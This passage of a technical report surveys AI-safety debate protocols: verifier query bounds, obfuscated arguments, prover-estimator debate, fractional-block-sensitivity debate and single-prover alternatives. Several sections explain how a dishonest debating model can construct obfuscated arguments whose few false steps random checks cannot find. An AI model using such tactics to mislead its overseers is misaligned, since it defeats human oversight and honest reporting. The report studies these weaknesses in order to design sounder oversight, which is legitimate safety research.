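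The method also works when the verifier runs a long computation. In an ordinary debate, the verifier might read the entire exchange and run a program on it. Alice can write out that program's steps too, and Bob can point to one mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a verifier who reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

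They also prove that the verifier can't do much better. A verifier that reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the verifier must be able to reach a million positions, so it must read at least 20 bits. Letting the verifier make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

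The paper's conclusion gives around 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. The theorems support 20 as a minimum, but the upper bound rises with the size of the circuit, to about 43 bits for a trillion gates. The true number might still be close to the minimum. Proving that some specific problem in NP needs at least log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such lower bound so far is about 5n.

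The small number of bits depends on Alice writing a record as long as the computation. For a billion gates, that record is 125 megabytes, which a computer can easily produce. The definition also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. They don't need it for a billion-gate circuit, because both can run the circuit, but the PSPACE result relies on it. The authors leave open how many bits a verifier would need if the debaters had limited computing power.

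The verifier, by contrast, must not make mistakes. If it misread each bit 1% of the time, at least one of the 33 bits would be wrong in about 28% of debates, and an error in the gate number would usually send the verifier to a gate that Alice had filled in correctly. Random misreadings are easy to fix because each bit has a definite value. Reading each bit three times and taking the majority would require 99 readings and reduce the chance of any error to about 1%.

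A person's opinion about a flawed study may have no such value. The circuit theorem contains no human judgements. Alice, Bob and the verifier all know the circuit, and the verifier checks the disputed gate against a fixed rule. If that gate were instead a question to a person, finding it would still take only 30 bits. Settling it would take one answer if everyone agreed. If people disagreed, the 2023 protocol as printed would need about 20 million answers for K = 1, and more for a larger K. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list how such questions would affect the total as an open problem.

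## Arguments with flaws too hard to find, and the prover-estimator protocol

The halving protocol works only if Bob knows which half contains the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in ordinary-language debates could often leave an honest opponent sure that the conclusion was wrong but unable to say which step was wrong. They had tested the 2018 debate game with human debaters and judges and fixed several other faults in it, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they had no fix for this one.

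### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument has only a few false steps and is too large for random checks to find them. Bob's best honest reply is that each step has a small chance of being false.

The usual example is a question about prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, she divides the possible factors into q ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the ranges stop at the number's square root, exactly one of her q subclaims is false. Bob has to pick a range, Alice divides it again, and so on. If Bob could reliably pick the range that contains a factor, he could factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible.

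Now suppose an honest debater argues that RSA-2048 is not prime, by proving that the test works. The proof consists of a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma makes the test reliable. A dishonest opponent can answer exactly as Bob did, by saying that one part must be wrong but he can't tell which. A judge who checks single steps will find them correct every time in the honest argument and almost every time in the dishonest one.

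Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake is some evidence that the proof is correct. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and they give a method for constructing such cases.

The recipe is clearest in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. She can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. In ordinary language, she looks for subclaims that would probably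 be true if her answer were right and have about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After finding enough of them, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer easily.

### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano's human debaters argued about physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each side stated a set of claims and objected to the other's, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. Early judges from an online work platform were often careless, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition was meant to ensure that the debate problems would still be hard for the judges.

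As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. In their example trees, the early splits don't show which half contains the mistake, and finding it seems to require reading every claim.

The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Two of them already had around 30 claims when less than half the tree had been written out, and the largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

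This is good evidence that people can make such arguments, but it doesn't show how often the arguments would win, because the report gives worked examples and no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw in one of the trees, the reply was that they had not done so systematically. The tactic's value was also less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse matters.

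### Why longer debates do not help

If Bob can't tell which of q subclaims is false, he can only choose one at random, so his chance of following the flaw through d levels is (1/q)^d.

| Width (q) | Levels (d) | Claims at the bottom | Chance of reaching the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 32 | 4 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

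Adding levels without narrowing the splits makes the flaw harder to reach. Using more levels with narrower splits makes no difference if the number of claims at the bottom stays the same, because the chance of reaching the flaw depends only on that number. Twenty rounds were enough for a million-step computation when Bob knew where to look, but if he is guessing, they almost always end at a true claim and Alice wins.

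Repeating the debate works, but slowly. With a million claims at the bottom, the two sides would need about 727,000 debates to have an even chance of reaching the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can run this many checks could have the debaters write out their entire arguments and use a model trained to imitate a human to check every step.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a bad one. Random checking can do this when the argument is small, or when it would still be correct with a few flaws in it. For example, if an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its bottom claims are false, 22 random checks of a failed argument have about a 90% chance of finding a false claim, however large the argument is. Debaters limited to polynomial time would let the judge decide only problems in the complexity class MA, where a randomised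 checker can read a complete proof of reasonable length, whereas the original result reached PSPACE.

They also expected amplification to have the same problem, because a person can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a plain account of it, and the full paper has the exact rules. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

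1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The verifier uses Bob's probabilities to draw a true or false value for each subclaim, and works out whether the main claim would follow. If Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction Alice named, she gains on average; if it was off in the other direction, she loses.
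5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the draw.

Alice's reward in each round is proportional to the gap between the outcome and Bob's probability, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and Alice then shows that the claim is true only if two subclaims are both true. If Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 0.7 independently, the claim follows in only 49% of draws. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.41 on average, before any weighting by round. She would have lost 0.41 on average by saying "too low" and gained nothing by saying "about right".

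Now suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high". Under the older rules, she would have won nine debates out of ten.

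Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent from one round to the next. He knows the main claim is false, so he has given it a probability near zero. But if he gave each of its ten subclaims an independent probability of 0.9, all ten would come out true in 35% of draws, which would make the main claim true. The 2025 protocol therefore lets him adjust each probability based on the values already drawn, so that exactly one subclaim comes out false.

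Adjusting the probabilities this way can reward Alice even when Bob knows as much as she does. Suppose there are two subclaims, exactly one of them false, and the draw makes the first one false. Bob's adjusted probability for the second is then 1. If Alice takes the second into the next round and says that figure is too high, she is right half the time and gains 0.5 on average. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an error in the 2025 main theorem and state the stability condition in terms of marginal probabilities, the probability of each subclaim taken by itself. In the example, both are 0.5, so Alice can't expect to gain from either subclaim.

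### What the theorem promises

The main result, Theorem 6.1, depends on stability. In the 2025 version, an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρ × ε. The theorem sets ρ to 1/2, so an error has to shrink by at least half each time it moves up a level.

The theorem covers questions of length n whose full, human-checkable argument has up to n^c steps. It uses a depth of d = log n / log(8/ε) − 1 and a width of q = O(c × (8/ε)^c). Its two halves are as follows:

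- **Completeness.** If the argument is stable and Alice knows the answer to every subclaim in it, an honest Alice expects a reward of at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds on all but 2γ of them.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward to P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that the designer chooses. Bob is a circuit with O(q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²) gates, each of which can consult Alice.

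So if Alice earns close to 1/n, she must be right on nearly all the questions. A second theorem shows that, at equilibrium, she is wrong on less than a 4ε fraction of them.

The 2025 paper's parameters are impossible at any realistic size. With ε = 0.1, a question of 512,000 bits and c = 2, the depth is only two, but the width q is on the order of 12,800 subclaims, leaving out the constant factor. The factor 2^(2q) in Bob's size would have more than 7,700 digits. The paper treats q as independent of n, so the result is a real improvement in the limit of large n.

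The revised theorem replaces the pair (ε, ρ) with a single number ρ, which can be larger than 1. This ρ measures how much errors can grow from one level to the next and is closely related to fractional block sensitivity. The honest Alice's guaranteed reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and Bob's circuit has size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²). For the equilibrium result, η must be as small as ε/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 2, d = 5 levels, ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is about 16 trillion gates for q = 3 subclaims per level, 1.7 quadrillion for q = 5, and 10^20 for q = 10.

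These are upper bounds, and a cleverer Bob might need far less effort. The 2025 paper leaves open whether any lower bound exists. But the bounds do qualify the claim that Bob needs effort "comparable" to Alice's. His effort doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are, so she can't defeat him by hiding a factoring problem in one of them. However, the bound on his effort is still a very large multiple of hers unless q is tiny.

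The exponential comes from how the proof constructs Bob. He starts by treating all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish his draws from the true answers, the construction makes a small adjustment to his probabilities that works against the test, and it repeats this until no such test is left. A standard result on online gradient descent, a method of making small corrections one after another, limits how many adjustments he needs. But each adjustment has to update the whole list of combinations, which has 1,024 entries for ten subclaims and about a billion for 30.

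Nobody could carry out this construction, because each nudge requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him. It also assumes that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows. In reply to a question about his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving explained that Alice and Bob are meant to be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

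### Why only an honest Alice needs stability

An honest Alice is rewarded for catching Bob in a large error, but he can avoid being caught if her argument is fragile. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 20 subclaims, all of which have to hold. Bob gives the claim a probability of only 36%. When she lists the subclaims, he gives each one 95%, which is consistent because 0.95^20 is about 0.36. If she picks one that also rests on 20 subclaims, he can give each of those 99.74%. If the judge then rules that one of these is true, Bob is off by only 0.26 percentage points, even though his estimate for the original claim was off by 64 points and all his estimates were consistent.

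Stability rules this out. In a stable argument, as Brown-Cohen and Irving describe it, 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce, for example, 95% confidence in the main claim. To give that main claim 36%, Bob has to assign a low probability to a subclaim that Alice can show is true.

Soundness works differently because it only has to limit the reward a dishonest Alice can get. Bob's probabilities match the truth as far as she can tell, so she can't predict which way they are wrong, however fragile her argument is.

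The paper says that stability is needed for usefulness, not for safety. A true but fragile argument earns little, so the method may fail to teach a model some correct answers, but it doesn't reward wrong ones. The paper also says that a developer can judge success by Alice's average reward, which falls below a known level if she can't find stable arguments. With the 2025 figures above, that level is about two millionths of the largest possible last-round payment, so measuring it would take a very large number of debates.

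### Later rounds pay much more

The completeness proof also needs later rounds to carry larger rewards. Bob can lie for several rounds in a way that loses Alice money, and the round in which she catches him has to make up for all of it. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, the reward for round k is therefore proportional to r^k, where the reward ratio r has to be at least 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and r = 10, a five-round debate has weights of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so a contest settled in round one is worth 1/10,000 of the same contest settled in round five.

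The exact ratio depends on the version of the theorem:

| Version | Growth per round | Round one relative to round five |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 post, ε = 0.1, smallest r | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| 2025 theorem, ε = 0.1 | 80 | 1/40,960,000 |
| 2026 theorem, ρ = 2 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 2026 theorem, ρ = 4 | 4 | 1/256 |

This schedule may make training difficult, though that is an inference from the rewards, not an experimental result. Reinforcement learning estimates how good a move is from rewards that vary by chance. Suppose the last round has a weight of 1 and the judge's mistakes there add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a ratio of 10, a full-sized win in round one adds 0.0001. Just reducing the noise in the average to that size would take about a million debates. A model might learn to argue well about small claims near the bottom long before it learned anything about opening a debate.

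Developers could rescale the rewards so that every round counts equally, or train each round separately. Rescaling would undermine the completeness proof, which relies on a late win making up for the earlier losses. The revised theorem eases the problem for arguments with a small ρ.

### Buying stability with independent evidence

When an argument needs every step to hold, supporting each step with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote can sometimes make it stable. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

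Suppose Alice supports each of the 20 necessary subclaims in the earlier example with five independent pieces of evidence. If Bob gives each piece a 95% chance of being right, a majority of the five will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. All 20 subclaims then hold with a probability of 97.7%, compared with 36% before. Bob can no longer justify a low probability for the main claim by slightly lowering his probability for each piece of evidence.

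The votes have to be repeated at every level, so the amount of evidence needed grows exponentially with depth. With five-way votes and five levels, each original judgement needs 5^5, or 3,125, independent pieces of evidence. The 2025 theorem also requires each piece to have an error rate of at most ε/4n, even when all the other answers are known. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is at most one error in 40,000. Less reliable evidence is enough if there is correspondingly more of it.

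This calculation also uses the 2025 definition of stability, which limits Bob's error on each piece whatever the other draws are. If only the marginal probabilities count, he can make his errors coincide. He can arrange for five pieces that each fail 5% of the time to fail three at a time, which makes the majority wrong in up to 8.3% of draws, so the vote no longer reduces the error. A conclusion that rests on one large vote is still much more robust than one that needs every subclaim, because the majority's error rate can be at most about double that of a single piece.

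The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. Five news reports that rely on the same interview may look like five confirmations, and asking the judge about each report separately won't reveal the common source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that establishing independence requires other knowledge, such as how the evidence came about. They suggest that the debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but leave open how a judge would decide.

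Stability by itself affects only the protocol's usefulness, but using voting to obtain it makes safety depend on the evidence being independent. With voting, the debaters argue about whether the majority of the evidence supports each step, and soundness applies to that question. If the pieces of evidence share an error, its answer can differ from the answer to the original question, and the protocol will reward Alice for the wrong answer.

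### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes praised the technical work when Brown-Cohen and Irving's post came out, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her most specific objection was to the stability condition, which she read as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That would exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

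Irving didn't dispute this in his reply. He said the requirements were stability, compactness and Alice knowing the answers to her subclaims. The last mattered, he said, because without it one could rewrite a problem as polynomials, much as Feige and Kilian did, and get any amount of independent evidence that no debater could evaluate.

Proof-like arguments meet the 2026 definition, but with a high ρ. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, errors can grow by a factor of q at each level, and the guaranteed reward over d levels is 1/q^(d+1). For ten subclaims and three levels, that is 1/10,000, less than the 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a single flaw by choosing at random. Barnes's objection therefore still holds for large proofs in terms of the resources required.

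She also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original 2020 post. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, asked what her concern was. He suggested that she might have already known that obfuscation only threatened completeness, or might think that the existence of a small circuit for Bob was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always regarded it as a completeness problem, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part, she said, is to reward honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, such as the proof that a primality test works.

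The two sides disagree less on this point than the paper's title suggests. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that their paper offers one route to stability and doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's opening comment. The protocol adds a way for Bob to reject an obfuscated argument without searching it for the flaw, and a proof that the computation this takes doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

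Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments could be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because most things a model knows have a compact and stable justification. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would have known where to look if there had been a flaw. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, which distinguishes the primality proof from the list of factor ranges.

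Pfau thought the practical question was how much it would cost to train with debate, and he proposed a type of test problem. The debaters argue over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. They see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is correct, so the honest one has to argue from what would be natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

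### Testing for obfuscation between AI systems

Experiments with language models as debaters have shown some gains in judges' accuracy, but they provide little evidence about obfuscation. Irving thought in 2025 that the experiments since 2020, on debate and other forms of scalable oversight, had been too underpowered to detect the problem. UK AISI hoped to run more studies with people and to build data sets aimed specifically at obfuscated arguments.

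Barnes wanted such studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Studies that aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each example has to be shallow and take little effort. Obfuscation is unlikely to appear in a debate with only a handful of claims.

A more direct test would use arguments with a flaw in a known place and record how often Bob chooses the branch that contains it. If he is right at 50% of two-way splits, he is doing no better than guessing. At 90%, he would follow the flaw through five levels 59% of the time but through ten levels only 35%, so good results in short debates would not rule out a serious weakness in long ones. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both models read an argument step by step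 and comparing the probabilities they assign to each claim. If Bob correctly doubts the conclusion but gives the false step a probability no lower than the true ones, the argument is obfuscated for him.

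## What each level of depth costs when arguments are sensitive to error

If Bob can't tell which subclaim is false, he can still pick one at random, and his chance of picking a false one depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion. Li and colleagues based their October 2026 protocol, fractional block sensitivity (FBS) debate, on this fact. Alice may use only arguments in which a wrong conclusion requires many wrong subclaims, or a few that Bob is likely to pick. Bob then draws subclaims with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. Each level of depth multiplies the number of debates needed by up to ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity.

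### The steps of the protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the width, the depth, an upper limit on ρ and an aggregator, which is a rule for getting from the answers about the subclaims to an answer about the main claim. A majority vote is one such rule. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If the aggregator doesn't turn those answers into her answer to the main claim, she loses immediately.
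3. Bob calculates ρ from the aggregator and her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she also loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
5. After d levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers in the field support it. Each subclaim says that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the aggregator is a majority vote. People must also be able to see easily that this vote would settle the main claim, or the protocol rejects the split. The counts of judgements below exclude that check.

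### Fractional block sensitivity

A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. To find ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks containing it may add up to at most 1. The largest total weight that this allows is ρ:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain subclaim i, for every i.

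This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum under linear constraints. It has a matching minimisation problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim a weight t_i of zero or more and requires the weights in every sensitive block to total at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the t_i is ρ. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks and the second as hitting every block.

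Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. Bob draws subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, so he hits any sensitive block at least 1/ρ of the time. If Alice lies about block B with probability w_B/ρ, no subclaim is false more than 1/ρ of the time. Neither player can therefore guarantee a better detection probability than 1/ρ.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of a very large literature supported her claim, a quarter of those answers would have to be wrong, and ρ would be 4.

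| Papers in favour, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed to reverse the vote | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses if she reports 60 papers in favour, even if that count is right. A higher limit would let her make the argument but would require more debates.

A conjunction needs all q of its subclaims to be true, so it is as sensitive to error as an argument with q subclaims can be. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so each block can have a weight of 1 and ρ = q. The halving protocol is a conjunction of two subclaims at every level. Over 20 levels, its sensitivities multiply to 2^20, the number of steps in the computation, so FBS debate saves nothing there. At the other extreme, a claim that needs only one true subclaim has ρ = 1 if Alice marks exactly one as true,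 because Bob picks that one.

### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting every answer in B would make the aggregator reverse her conclusion, so B is nonempty and is a sensitive block. Bob's weights on B sum to at least 1, and all his weights sum to at most ρ. If he samples a subclaim in proportion to its weight, he picks one that Alice answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

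The same argument applies to the subclaim Bob has drawn, so after d levels the judge faces a wrong answer with probability at least ρ^-d, even if Bob doesn't know which answers are wrong. If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses sooner, which only helps Bob.

An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer every subclaim and keep each split within the limit. If the judge never errs, a single loss at the bottom therefore proves that she gave a wrong answer somewhere. A dishonest Alice wins all N debates with probability at most (1 − ρ^-d)^N. Varying her argument between debates doesn't help, because the bound on each debate holds for every strategy. Catching her with 95% probability takes about 3 × ρ^d debates, each using one judgement.

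| Depth | Debates, ρ = 2 | Debates, ρ = 4 | Debates, ρ = 10 | Claims at the bottom, width 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 190 | 2,990 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 95 | 3,070 | 300,000 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 3,070 | 3.1 million | 30 billion | 9 × 10^19 |

At one minute each, the judgements in the ρ = 4 column would take about three hours at depth 3, 51 hours at depth 5 and 26 years of full-time work at depth 10. Exhaustive checking at width 99 would take about eight years even at depth 3.

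### Why the cost counts as polynomial

ρ^d grows exponentially with depth, but Li and colleagues describe the saving over exhaustive search as polynomial, because in the standard setting the depth grows only like the logarithm of the question's length, n. If d = log₂ n, then 4^d is n² and 99^d is about n^6.6. Both are polynomials in n, and the first is far smaller. For n = 1,024, the depth is 10 and n² is about a million, which is how a polynomial cost comes to 3.1 million judgements.

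The exponent also depends on the constant factor in the depth, which the notation omits. If the depth were 2 log₂ n, the overhead would grow like n⁴ instead of n².

Wide, shallow arguments need far fewer debates than narrow, deep ones with a similar number of claims at the bottom. Three levels of 99-way votes have about 970,000 bottom claims and need about 190 debates. Six levels of nine-way votes, each with six in favour, have about 531,000 bottom claims and need about 2,180 debates, because ρ is 3 in that case. Twenty levels of two-way conjunctions have about a million bottom claims and need 3.1 million debates.

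Greater width also means more work for Alice and Bob. Alice must answer 99 subclaims at each level, and Bob's calculation has a constraint for every sensitive block. Symmetry makes that calculation trivial for a majority vote, but 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10^29 subsets, so a less regular aggregator could make it infeasible.

### A lower bound on the questions

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. Any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. For ε = 5% and ρ = 4, the minimum is 58 questions at depth 3, 922 at depth 5 and about 944,000 at depth 10. Repeating FBS debate takes a little over three times as many.

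The proof treats the whole tree as one aggregator of its bottom claims and shows that the sensitivities of the levels multiply to at least ρ^d. So no matter how a checker spreads m questions over the bottom claims, some sensitive block receives a question with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the answers in that block would reverse the right verdict, but the checker would usually see the same replies as before. The bound applies even to a checker that sees the whole tree in advance, gets help from an honest Bob and can exchange any messages with Alice.

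The result rests on three assumptions:

- Every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ.
- The questions at the bottom are all different. If all q parts of a conjunction ask the same thing, one answer settles them all. Real arguments often rely on the same source at several points, which could make them cheaper to check.
- The only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask it. The proof allows the answers to different questions to be completely unrelated. A checker might need fewer questions if it could infer, for example, that a judge who rejects one study for its method will reject others that use the same method.

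The bound also counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. Li and colleagues note that the older single-exchange protocol could settle the same tree with one question to the judge, but the debaters would have to work through every bottom claim. At depth 3 and width 99, this might be worthwhile, since Alice would write out 970,299 claims to avoid 189 human judgements. In FBS debate, she would answer about 56,000 subclaims in total. At depth 5, the single-exchange protocol would need 9.5 billion claims, compared with about 1.5 million answers in FBS debate.

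### When the judge makes mistakes

The theorems assume a judge who never errs. The figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations, not Li and colleagues'. Suppose the judge errs at random in 1% of debates. At depth 3 with ρ = 4, an honest Alice loses at least one of 190 debates with probability 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85%, so a single loss no longer proves that she lied.

The overseer has to use loss rates to tell whether Alice is honest. An honest Alice loses 1% of debates, while a dishonest one who hides her errors as well as possible loses about 2.5%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 760 debates, by the normal approximation. Each extra level of depth divides the gap between the two rates by four but leaves the judge's noise almost unchanged, so the number of debates needed soon grows like ρ^(2d) instead of ρ^d.

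| Depth, with ρ = 4 | Judge never errs | Judge errs 1% of the time | Judge errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 | 760 | 6,600 |
| 5 | 3,070 | 122,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 120 billion | 1.7 trillion |

An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. But these models judged whole debates, and the small claim at the bottom of a tree may be easier to judge.

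Independent mistakes can be corrected with few extra answers. Holland and colleagues assume that asking the same question again gives an independent answer. Whenever Alice loses, the overseer can then put the last claim to two more judges and count the loss only if all three agree. With a 1% error rate, an honest Alice loses about one debate in a million, and 190 debates require only about four extra answers.

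This doesn't work if most judges make the same mistake about a question. The overseer then has only loss rates, and interpreting them requires knowing how often judges are wrong about the claims at the bottom of the tree. That rate depends partly on Alice, because she chooses the argument.

### Improvements on prover-estimator debate

FBS debate covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, because the corrected definition of stability amounts to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. But its guarantees are stronger, because the ρ^-d bound holds for each question separately and Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice.

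Honesty is a dominant strategy for Bob in the sense that, by following this recipe, he beats every dishonest Alice with high probability over enough repeated debates. He would do better in any single debate if he happened to know which subclaim was false and picked it.

Wide votes are also much more practical in FBS debate than in prover-estimator debate. The bound on Bob's size in prover-estimator debate contains the factor 2^(3q), which has 90 digits when q is 99. In FBS debate, Bob only has to draw one of the supporting papers at random, giving each the same weight.

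Both protocols' guarantees weaken with depth. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice a reward of only 1/256 in prover-estimator debate. A dishonest Alice may still win a single FBS debate of that size with probability 63/64. Whether training can pick up so small a difference is a separate question.

FBS debate also doesn't use Bob's knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past the ρ^d barrier by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't have such a protocol.

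### Proofs with only one AI system

If Bob needs only the structure of the argument, a second AI system may be unnecessary. For majority votes, an ordinary program could play his part. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the opponent in *How to Avoid Debate*, objecting that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

A single-prover proof can't work for every computation that consults a black-box judge. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which says roughly that if the output depends on every one of the judge's answers, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. In their cheapest protocol for robust computations:

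1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question to the judge with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation outputs "yes" when run with those answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them and puts those questions to the judge.

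If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the random checks miss them all with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the output is still correct because of robustness. The number of rounds stays constant however long the computation is. The guarantee covers only provers that run in polynomial time, since a more powerful one might break the cryptography. Another version works against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more rounds and more questions.

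In a three-level tree where every vote on the way down splits 66 to 33, at least 17³, or 4,913, of the 970,299 bottom answers must be wrong to reverse the conclusion. That is about 0.5%, so uniform random checks need about 590 judgements to catch a lie with 95% probability. FBS debate needs 190 or fewer because Bob draws only from the papers that Alice counts in her favour. Li and colleagues describe ε-robustness as the special case in which every answer has the same weight.

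The single prover also has to work out all 970,299 answers, and the verifier needs an explicit description of the whole computation from the start. In FBS debate, Alice can make up the tree as she goes and fill in only the branches Bob draws.

Chen and colleagues' second protocol needs only one question to the judge and no robustness, but it requires the judge's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. They show how to convert a database into this form, but a human judge poses the same obstacle as in arithmetisation. They haven't tested either protocol experimentally, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for the first protocol.

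## Errors in deep trees of subquestions

A debate follows one path through a tree of claims, but amplification uses the answers from every branch. A mistake in any subquestion can therefore reach the final answer. Answering each subquestion several times and taking a vote prevents this very well if the mistakes are independent, but hardly at all if the same mistake appears in most of the answers.

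### Humans consulting HCH

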